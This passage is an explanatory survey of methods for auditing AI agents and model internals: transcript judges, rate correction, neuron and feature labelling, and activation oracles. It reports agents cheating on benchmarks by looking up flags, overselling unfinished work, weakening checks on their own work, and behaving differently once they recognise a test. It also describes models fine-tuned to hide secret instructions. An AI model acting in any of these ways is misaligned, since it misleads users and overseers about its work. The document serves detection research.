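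Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI checked 14 models for flag-guessing on Cybench, and all of them tried it on at least one task. None succeeded, so an evaluator who looks only at successful runs would miss this behaviour.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how its researchers built the judges. They began with "overzealous" versions that flagged, for instance, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the official one. People then removed the false alarms and made the rules more precise. The judges had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so the researchers supplied that information. The judges became significantly more reliable when they were also given the official solutions. Several models judged each transcript, and their disagreements showed which rules were unclear.

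Some of the "cheating" broke no stated rule, because CAISI had never told models not to look up Cybench flags online. These cases still invalidate the score, since an agent that copies a flag has not demonstrated hacking skill, but they are weak evidence that a model disobeys instructions. CAISI has since added clearer rules, which also reduced the judges' false alarms. It now runs coding evaluations offline and limits internet access in cybersecurity evaluations to installing packages and visiting approved sites.

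CAISI's procedure resembles the one for Inspect Scout, partly because CAISI contributed to the joint paper and, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, to Scout's design. In the refusal example, the hand-labelled transcripts could reveal both false alarms and missed cases. In the cheating example, CAISI's staff confirmed every successful case they reported, but they warn that the judges may have missed others. The counts therefore show that cheating happened, but not how often.

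### From a judge's count to a rate

Estimating how often a behavior occurs requires a judge that applies the same standard to every transcript. Docent calls the written standard a rubric. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies two rubrics to 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. One covers "overselling", in which an agent leads the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than it is. The other covers "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission.

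Anthropic's Claude Fable expanded a plain description of each behaviour into a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which the researchers edited. They ran each rubric on 100 random sessions, compared the verdicts with a small set of hand labels and revised the rubric. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every "severe" verdict, and used the disagreements to revise the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

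The judge found overselling in 34.7% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and monitor evasion in 14.7%, with severe cases in 1.8% and 1.9% of sessions respectively. In Transluce's own sessions, it found overselling in 5.7% and monitor evasion in 0.7%, with severe cases in 0.1% and 0.0%.

A judge's count includes false alarms and leaves out the cases it missed. If researchers know how often the judge makes each mistake, they can correct the total. Let $p$ be the true rate, $s$ the share of true cases that the judge catches and $f$ the share of the remaining transcripts that it wrongly flags. The judge will then report a rate of

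$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of true cases, wrongly flags 5% of the rest and reports that 12% of transcripts contain cheating. The true rate is

$$p = \frac{0.12-0.05}{0.90-0.05} \approx 0.082$$

or about 8.2%. In 1,000 transcripts, about 82 contain cheating. The judge catches 74 of them and wrongly flags 46 of the other 918, which makes 120. More than a third of its flags are wrong, although it makes the right call on about 95% of all transcripts.

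The correction also changes comparisons between models. If the same judge reported a 7% cheating rate for a second model, the corrected rate would be about 2.4%. The first model's corrected rate would be about 3.5 times as high as the second's, compared with less than twice as high before correction. This holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both models. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

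The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how well the judge's error rates were estimated. Suppose the researchers got the 5% false-alarm rate by checking 100 clean transcripts and finding five false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 12% down to 1%. Labelling more clean transcripts would narrow this range. An F1 score can't replace the judge's two error rates, because it combines both kinds of mistake in one number.

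Dubois and colleagues recommend including extra borderline and rare cases among the transcripts chosen for labelling, which is a good way to find faults in a rubric. But a judge will make mistakes more often on a sample full of borderline cases than on the whole collection. To estimate a rate, researchers need either a random sample or a way to weight the cases to match their real proportions.

False alarms matter most when a behaviour is rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary sessions as severe monitor evasion, it would produce Transluce's SWE-chat figure even if no agent had evaded anything. The judge flagged at most one of the lab's own 3,671 sessions (a rate that rounds to 0.0%), so it rarely raises false alarms on sessions like those. SWE-chat sessions may be harder to judge, however. One user, whose projects had detailed rules about code review, accounted for 41 of the severe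 cases, or almost half, so the rate could be much lower or higher with a different mix of users.

### Agents that answer questions about a collection

By 2026, Docent users could have an AI agent investigate transcripts for them. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent* page, a user types a question into a coding tool such as Claude Code, and the agent queries a database and reads individual transcripts. It then returns a report that cites the runs supporting each claim.

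Transluce used this approach to compare GPT-5.1 Codex with the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. The agent's instructions are to find the tasks on which the newer model did worse, compare its failed runs with the older model's successful runs on the same tasks, and check whether avoiding the suspected mistakes made a difference. This check guards against the common error of blaming a habit that is just as frequent in successful runs, which an agent may do if it reads only failures.

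An AI analyst can make other mistakes that don't show in its report. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) lists misread data, unjustified assumptions and examples picked to fit a story. A person could find these in the agent's logs, but the important decisions may be buried in hundreds of lines. To address this, Transluce has the agent write its analysis as a plan with two kinds of steps. A query step selects or counts data with DQL and gives the same answer every time. A reading step sends data from a query to a language model with a fixed prompt.

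Transluce's *Analysis Plans* documentation gives an example with four steps:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A reading step summarises the agent's mistakes in each one, using a separate call to a language model for every transcript.
3. A query collects the 100 summaries into a single list.
4. A reading step sends the list to a language model, which sorts the mistakes into 5 to 10 categories.

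Docent shows each step with its query or prompt, and adds a table of results once the step has run. A person can inspect the plan and approve the reading steps before any language model runs. If they change one step, Docent reuses the stored results of every step the change doesn't affect.

In a demonstration, Transluce had Claude Code look for cheating on SWE-rebench, another benchmark of software repairs. The plan's query selected 200 successful runs. A reviewer who reads the query can see that any cheating rate will describe only successful runs. If the agent had written only a final report, the reader might have assumed the rate covered the whole benchmark.

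The approval step is optional, and in its Terminal-Bench example, Transluce tells the agent to accept the plan automatically. A reviewer can't tell from the plan whether the model read each transcript correctly. If the model misreads one in step 2, the mistake carries into the categories in step 4. The citations may not reveal it, because each step can cite only the material it received directly. The categories therefore cite the summaries, and a person has to trace the summaries back to the transcripts. Researchers still need hand labels to measure how often the model misreads transcripts.

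### Behaviour and its causes

A transcript can show what an agent wrote and did, but it can't establish what caused it. In one run of AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will help with harmful tasks, Claude tried to open a file that didn't exist. The error message contained a folder name, `benchmark/harmful_tools`. Claude then refused to help the user plagiarise a short story. The sequence suggests that Claude refused because the folder name revealed the test, but Claude might have refused anyway.

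Docent's rerun function can test this. Meng and colleagues changed the folder name to `tools` and let the run continue, and Claude no longer refused. They don't say how many times they repeated the test, so the change could be due to chance. They had better evidence in a Cybench case, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found the flag in a configuration file. After they removed the flag from the file, the agent failed in all 10 new attempts.

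A model's account of its reasoning can differ from its computation, as Claude's description of carrying the 1 did, so an agent's written reasons may not be the cause of its actions. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents often wrote that skipping a check was "pragmatic" or "expedient" shortly before they skipped it, and Transluce concluded that overeagerness frequently motivated the severe cases. The transcripts show that the agents wrote these reasons, but not that the reasons caused the behavior.

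Relevant facts may also be missing from a transcript. Without the full codebase, Transluce's researchers could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Some users kept giving an agent work after it had overridden a safeguard, which might have meant they approved. Omissions were also hard to judge, because the researchers had to check the entire transcript to confirm that an agent had never run a required review.

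Researchers could test an agent's stated reason for skipping a check by deleting the reason from the transcript and rerunning the session many times from that point. If the agent then skipped the check less often, the reason would have contributed to the behaviour. If it skipped the check just as often, the cause might lie elsewhere in the input, or the skip might have been determined before the model wrote the reason.

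## Labelling neurons and features with another model

Rerunning a transcript can show that a sentence changed what an agent did, but not what happened inside the model in between. The oldest way to use one language model to explain another's internals is to have the first write short labels for parts of the second. A person can then see which parts were active on a given token and what they usually respond to.

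Researchers began by labelling neurons. A neuron is a unit in a layer's feed-forward network that computes a single number, its activity, from the whole list of numbers representing a token. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

### Explain, simulate, score

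The method has three steps:

1. Software runs the target model on a large collection of text and keeps the excerpts on which the neuron is most active. An explainer model reads some of them, with the activity of each token marked, and writes a label.
2. A second model, called the simulator, reads the label and some new excerpts. It predicts the neuron's activity on each token, from 0 to 10, without seeing the real values.
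3. Software compares the predictions with the neuron's real activity.

The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}}$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's real activity on token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulated activity, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship with it.

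Suppose the explainer has proposed two labels for a neuron, "deadlines" and "days of the week", and the test excerpt is "Essays are due on Friday".

| Token | Real activity | Predicted from "deadlines" | Predicted from "days of the week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| due | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Friday | 5 | 5 | 10 |

For "deadlines", both averages are 3 and the score is $60/\sqrt{80 \times 48} \approx 0.97$. For "days of the week", the score is $20/\sqrt{80 \times 80} = 0.25$, because the simulator failed to predict the strong activity on "due". The score ignores scale, so a simulator that predicted half of each real value would still score 1.

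OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, with a score for each. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good labels were "not very interesting". GPT-4's labels were also worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on how the neurons responded to them.

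In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) improved the scores mainly by generating many labels and keeping the best. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the label "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron responded to a string of letters, which the explainer had at first labelled as a topic.

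Choi and colleagues at Transluce labelled all 458,752 of the model's neurons at about $0.046 each, or $21,000 in total. On 100 random neurons, their labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. They had trained their simulator on labels from a similar explainer, which could have favoured the automatic labels, so they repeated the comparison with an ordinary language model as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the human ones. Because scores depend so much on the simulator, these results are hard to compare with the average of 0.151 in OpenAI's study, which also used a different target model and different text.

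### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

Many neurons have no good short label because they respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once:

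$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D c + b_D$$

The list $c$ gives the activity of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the lists $b_E$ and $b_D$ are what the SAE learns. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j |c_j|$$

The first term penalises differences between the activation and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The second penalises feature activity, so the SAE uses few features at a time. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

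SAE features come without names, so they need labels just as neurons do. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied OpenAI's scoring method to features from small models. Each score used ten fragments of 64 tokens, five on which the feature was highly active and five random ones. The features scored much higher on average than single dimensions of the activation and several other ways of dividing it up, though the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

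Individual labels were often poor. The first five features in one SAE scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The label with the negative score, "actions performed by a subject or object", was so vague that the simulator's predictions correlated slightly negatively with the feature's real activity.

SAEs also lose information. Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a small model with the SAE's reconstructions, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. An evaluator who examines only the features may miss whatever the SAE left out.

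### Labels as an interface

Once every neuron has a label, an evaluator can search a model's internals in plain language. Transluce's Monitor is an interface for doing this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A user asks the model a question and selects a part of the answer that looks wrong. Monitor finds neurons that were unusually active or that contributed strongly to the answer, and a language model groups those with related labels. The user can then strengthen or suppress a whole group and have the model answer again.

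Steinhardt's NeurIPS talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, presented Monitor as a way to investigate puzzling behaviour, such as a model's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In Transluce's demonstration, Monitor showed groups of neurons with labels about the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Both suggest an ordering in which 9.11 comes after 9.8, since September 11 follows September 8 and verse 9:11 follows verse 9:8. The model could answer correctly when such neurons were suppressed.

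Suppressing the neurons tests whether they contribute to the error, but it tests their labels only indirectly. Choi and colleagues found that "bible" neurons were also active on text unrelated to the Bible. The neurons might respond to pairs of numbers with a punctuation mark between them, which are common in verse references. Suppressing them would then correct the answer even if the model had never treated 9.11 as a verse. A user could check this by testing the same neurons on decimals, verse references and Bible passages without numbers. Choi and colleagues also report that the automatic grouping sometimes fails to produce informative groups.

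Neuronpedia is the main public site for this kind of exploration. It collects neurons and SAE features from many research groups and models. Users can search more than 50 million of them by label, or by entering a text to see which features it activates. Each feature has a page with its labels and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Users can also steer a model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model generates text. Researchers with private models or data can host their own copy of Neuronpedia. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a similar interface for steering Llama 3 with SAE features, but retired the demo in February 2026.

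A single feature rarely produces an answer, so Neuronpedia also displays circuits, which are groups of components that work together on a task. Anthropic released an open-source library for tracing circuits, and users can explore the results on Neuronpedia as attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which features influenced one another, and how strongly, in producing the output. Readers still rely on the feature labels to interpret the graph, so a wrong label may lead them to the wrong explanation for an answer even if the connections are correct.

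### Agents that choose their own experiments

In the explain-simulate-score method, researchers choose in advance which excerpts the explainer receives. If a neuron in an image model responds most strongly to photographs of dogs on grass, those photographs alone don't show whether the neuron detects dogs, grass or the combination. An agent could test this by generating a picture of a dog on sand and one of an empty lawn, then measuring the neuron's response to each.

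*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presented MAIA, an early agent of this kind that examined neurons in image models. MAIA could retrieve the images that most activated a neuron, create or edit images to test a guess, and revise the guess after seeing the neuron's response.

Later agents apply the same loop to language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that finds candidate features for a concept and then labels them. To test a label, its agent writes pairs of prompts that match except for the property in the label, and checks whether the feature responds to the right one. It then uses its wrong predictions to revise the label. If a feature has several unrelated meanings, the agent can keep several labels.

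A few rounds were enough to improve on ordinary automatic labels, though a further round did not always help. The agent was less able to write informative tests for abstract or context-dependent features. Labelling each feature also takes several calls to a language model, which makes the method expensive for an SAE with 100,000 features.

The researchers also tested the system on a network in which people had already identified some neurons by hand. Training had forced most of the network's weights to zero, which makes its circuits easier to follow. The agent found neurons for various kinds of Python syntax, including some of those already identified. In the agent's own tests of the labels, the neurons it found had a mean accuracy of over 75%. An ordinary language model has far more connections, so this result may not hold for one.

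Explaining a circuit is harder, because the agent has to describe what each component does and how the components work together. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents received circuits that researchers had already located. Agents built on stronger models usually proposed explanations grounded in the evidence. They failed more often when checking those explanations, because they planned too few causal tests or their code did not run properly. The paper recommends using such agents as assistants and keeping their failed experiments visible to human reviewers.

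Even a high success rate can be misleading if the known answers come from published research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested a circuit-analysis agent on six tasks and compared its explanations with those of human experts. The agent at first appeared competitive, but the comparison had several flaws. The underlying language model might have memorised the published explanation or guessed it without learning anything from the experiments. The experts' explanations were also sometimes incomplete, so an agent could lose marks for a correct discovery. The paper on circuit explainers reduced the risk of memorisation by including a circuit published after the reported training cutoffs of its proprietary models.

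*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) evaluates whether agents can carry out sparse autoencoder (SAE) research by themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, covers SAGE, an agent that explains SAE features.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Different explainers can label the same feature in very different ways. On Neuronpedia, one feature in Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "the" by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while OpenAI's o4-mini labels it as responding to Christian doctrinal terms such as "Scripture" and "God". An evaluator searching for religious features would find it only through o4-mini's label.

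Labels for the same feature can also agree on its subject but differ in how broadly they define it. One Neuronpedia feature is labelled both "phrases related to surveillance and monitoring" and "instances of the word 'monitoring'". The feature makes the model more likely to write "monitoring", but also "tracking" and "surveillance". This gives some support to the broader label, but it is evidence about the feature's effect on the output, while a label normally describes the input that activates the feature.

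The usual score is bad at detecting labels that are too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five excerpts with the highest activity and five random ones. The highest-activity excerpts contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. Its mistake would show only if a random excerpt contained "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five will is

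$$1-0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

The label would therefore escape detection 99.5% of the time, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

Huang and colleagues measured such errors in 300 of the best-scoring labels for GPT-2 neurons, all scoring at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them in sentences. Precision was the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron. Recall was the share of these passages that the label covered.

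Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the examples that fitted a label left the neuron inactive. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text that activated a neuron fell outside its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". The test was strict because it counted any activity above zero, so a label could lose recall by leaving out text that activated the neuron only very weakly. But among these 300 labels, those that scored higher on OpenAI's method were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

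*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores used to judge descriptions of neurons. It removes some of the cases that a description should cover, or adds cases that it shouldn't, and checks whether the score falls. Recall never fell when the description became too broad. In two tests on an image classifier, correlation computed on top-activating and random examples fell for 95% and 83% of the descriptions made too narrow, but for only 49% and 51% of those made too broad. Correlation over the whole dataset fell for at least 99% of descriptions with either error.

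Simulating whole datasets takes a lot of compute, but Cunningham and colleagues obtained much lower scores when they used only random fragments. They point out that 640 random tokens will probably contain strong activity for only the most common features, so even a good label for a rarer feature has little chance of scoring well.

The SAEBench benchmark uses a newer score based on an easier task. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that a language model predicts only whether a feature is active anywhere in a piece of text, and the score is the share of correct predictions. This avoids simulating every token, but when a feature is rare, accuracy can stay high even if the model misses texts where the feature is active. In the two image-classifier tests, accuracy over the whole dataset never fell when descriptions became too narrow. A more even mix of active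 and inactive texts would help, but the score would still depend on whether the inactive texts included near misses like "2001".

Labels based on the strongest examples can also leave out what a neuron does at lower levels of activity. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on these weaker responses. If a neuron was only weakly active when the model made the mistake an evaluator is investigating, its label may therefore describe a different kind of text.

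### Testing whether a feature matters

Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which would get the same label whether it makes the model begin the next word with a capital letter or helps count sentences.

Removing a feature can show how it affects the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, so the feature helped with words such as "let's". Other features responded to the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", so "apostrophes" would have been too broad a label for any of them.

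Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's labels could identify the neurons behind a behaviour. In one illustration, the model receives "The year after 2023 is", but with certain neurons set to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, comparing neurons chosen by their labels with the same number of random neurons.

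On most tasks, the labelled neurons had no more effect than the random ones. Neurons labelled for numbers had more effect, but far less than neurons the researchers had chosen by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words in the test. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect of changing all the neurons, so the labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way, which suggests that single neurons are often too small a unit to explain behaviour.

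SAE features can affect a model's output without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On average, the model scores the correct name, here "Mary", 3.73 logits higher than the other name. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Munigety trained an SAE and found features that responded strongly to particular names. As expected, removing one reduced the score by about 0.7 logits. But when Munigety removed fifteen at once, the model still chose the correct name in 98% of the test prompts.

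These fifteen features explained only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so the activations probably contained other information the model could use. The features that distinguished most sharply between names tended to have less effect on the answer (correlation −0.56). These figures come from one researcher's work on one small model and one task, so they may not apply to larger models. Still, they show why an evaluator can't assume that the feature with the clearest label caused the answer.

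Munigety then changed the wording and content of the prompts. The features were still active when expected, but they affected the answers much less. An evaluator who has confirmed a feature's effect on one set of prompts would therefore need to repeat the test on the prompts where the failure occurred.

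## Models that answer questions about activations

A label for a neuron or feature describes what it usually responds to, but evaluators often want to know about a particular moment, such as whether a model's activations represented the prompt as a test when it began its reply. Activation oracles are models that accept such questions in plain English. The evaluator gives the oracle a question and the whole activation, without first dividing the activation into features.

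### Putting a vector into a prompt

A model's activations all have the same length, so an activation from one run fits into another run of the same model. A researcher writes a prompt that contains a placeholder token, and software either replaces the placeholder's own activation with the one from the earlier run or adds the two together. For example, the prompt might consist of "Layer 18", three placeholders carrying activations from that layer, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the model processes the question, attention brings in information from the placeholders, and the model writes an answer.

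Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, answered questions about activations using models that had not been trained for the task. Later that year, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and fine-tuned a model on examples with known answers. The first models trained for this task covered narrow subjects, such as what a model assumed about its user. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on more varied examples and tested them on questions very different from the training questions.

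Their oracles add the activation to the placeholder's list at an early layer, after adjusting its size:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own list at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the activation from the target model, and the double bars mean a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If $h_i$ is $(3, 4)$, which has a length of 5, and $v_i$ is $(0, 20)$, the result is $(3, 4) + 5 \times (0, 1) = (3, 9)$. An activation of $(0, 2)$ would give the same result, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its length. It can therefore accept activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations, without rescaling. When the researchers overwrote the placeholder's list at this layer instead, the vectors' length grew 100,000-fold during training.

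### Training an activation oracle

Each oracle starts as a copy of its target model. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. For the open-weight models, they used about a million training examples of three kinds.

| What the oracle has to answer | Source of the correct answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden system prompt, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | A model that can read the system prompt | 64,000 |
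| Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets | 336,000 |
| Which words came before or after the activation | The text itself | 600,000 |

A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions to a model, for example to talk like a pirate. In many of these examples, the activations come only from the user's message or the model's reply, so the oracle has to infer the instruction from its effect on those activations. The prediction examples need no labels, so they are easy to produce in large numbers. They also teach the oracle to recover nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that many apparent successes come from paraphrasing that text, a problem known as text inversion.

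During training, the activations came from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target's layers. The tests used only the halfway point. Training took little compute by the standards of the field, at about 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 processor-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. But an oracle takes more compute to use than an SAE. It generates each answer token by token, so answering one question takes more compute than producing the activation did.

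### Hidden knowledge and planted misalignment

All the training activations came from the ordinary versions of the target models, but in the main tests the oracles had to explain activations from copies that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something.

One test used 20 copies of Gemma that researchers had fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "cloud", without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues asked each model for its word, collected the activations on that prompt and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The word did not appear in the prompt, so the oracle could not simply have copied it. The oracle was right only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that used the model's internals was right 4% of the time.

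In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B received an extra instruction in base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model had learned to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method based on internals. A third test used Gemma models that had learned to treat the user as male or female while denying that they knew. The oracle beat the earlier methods in this test and in Taboo. In the base64 test, the best method overall was to write the opening of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and have the model complete it, which requires no access to activations.

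The fourth test concerned models with harmful training. The researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, which made six models. Half of each training set was ordinary conversation, to make the flaw less obvious. The procedure compared each model with its original:

1. Both models read the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.
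2. Software subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first ten tokens.
3. The oracle received the differences and described them ten times, in answer to "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"
4. An auditing agent built on GPT-5 read the descriptions, could also question both models, and proposed what the fine-tuning had been about.
5. A judge scored the proposal from 1 to 5.

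The oracle averaged about 2, the same as an existing method that needed around 100 runs of tuning. Agents with no access to activations did slightly worse. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but did not recognise that the advice was harmful. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible, because five of the six models hardly ever misbehaved outside their subject. But an agent could also score 4 by naming the subject and recognising that the training was unsafe. Once it knew the subject was finance, for example, it could have asked the model for financial advice and seen that the advice was reckless. The result is therefore good evidence that oracles can provide leads, but weaker evidence that they can detect misalignment.

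A simpler test used models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle had to supply details such as the person's favourite food. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all three kinds of training data. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, where the choice of training data made no clear difference. These scores may understate what an oracle can do, since the models' own knowledge was fragile. The models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

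More varied training data usually helped, and the full mixture gave the best score in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Because adding a kind of data also adds examples, the researchers separately compared training sets of 400,000 examples each on Qwen3-8B. The set that included text prediction did better on most measures than the one with only system-prompt and yes-or-no questions. The full million examples did better still, so both variety and quantity mattered. Variety also made results depend less on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. An oracle trained only on system prompts scored 91% on the user's gender with the best learning rate but 65% with the second-best.

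### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle doesn't explain how it reached its answer. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the oracle may have drawn a conclusion itself, for instance that a user is Irish, when the target model never did.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make answers easier to check by passing them through a small set of concepts. Their system has two parts. An encoder reads an activation from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measures how strongly each of 32,768 learned concepts is present. It keeps the 16 strongest and turns them back into a vector:

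$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $a$ is the activation, $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{emb}}$ are learned, and TopK sets everything except the 16 largest values to zero. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives $a'$ and the question but never the original activation. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick out concepts that are useful for many different ones.

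This encoder and decoder learn together to predict text, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce the activation. The target reads 32 tokens from a web page, the encoder reads the target's activations on the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumed about its users.

Another model labels each concept, so a person can look up what information the decoder received. The set of concepts is small for a single token, but a 50-token message can produce up to 800 entries. The labels can also be wrong in all the same ways as labels for SAE features.

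Huang and colleagues compared their decoder with a LatentQA model that had the same training data but no such restriction. In one test, they disguised requests for dangerous instructions, for example as part of a dream, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. On the dream prompts, the decoder identified the dangerous request 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On another disguise, removing the restriction at inference time more than tripled the decoder's score.

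In a second test, the researchers asked Llama for very large prime numbers and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder and the LatentQA model revealed the hint far more often. The hint was in the user's message, though, so a system could also have passed by recovering the message's wording. A third test avoided this problem by adding a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the activations for the message "Hi." The decoder named the concept much more often than the LatentQA model or Llama itself. However, an ordinary SAE found more directly relevant concepts than the new encoder among those most similar to the added vector.

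### Better training data and new tests

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) addresses two common complaints, that oracles invent details and that they give answers too vague to be wrong. It attributes part of the problem to the system-prompt questions used in training. An activation often does not contain the answer to these questions, so training on them rewards guessing.

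For their replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations there. The researchers also used text written by the target model instead of web pages for the prediction examples, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which the activation enters the oracle.

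They built AObench, a set of eleven tests, to measure the effect. In one test, the oracle must predict whether the target is about to abandon its current line of reasoning. Another gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different text. An oracle that only recovers those tokens would give the same answer each time, so different answers suggest that it uses more than the tokens.

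Together, the four changes raised the average chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single step. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specificity from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say the main benefit is an oracle that is easier to use. Oracles they trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes (simple classifiers that detect one property in an activation) but never clearly beat them.

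The researchers also found that asking the same question repeatedly helps. In a version of the Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only the cases in which at least eight answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. This method works when an oracle's mistakes vary between attempts, but it can't filter out a wrong answer that the oracle gives consistently.

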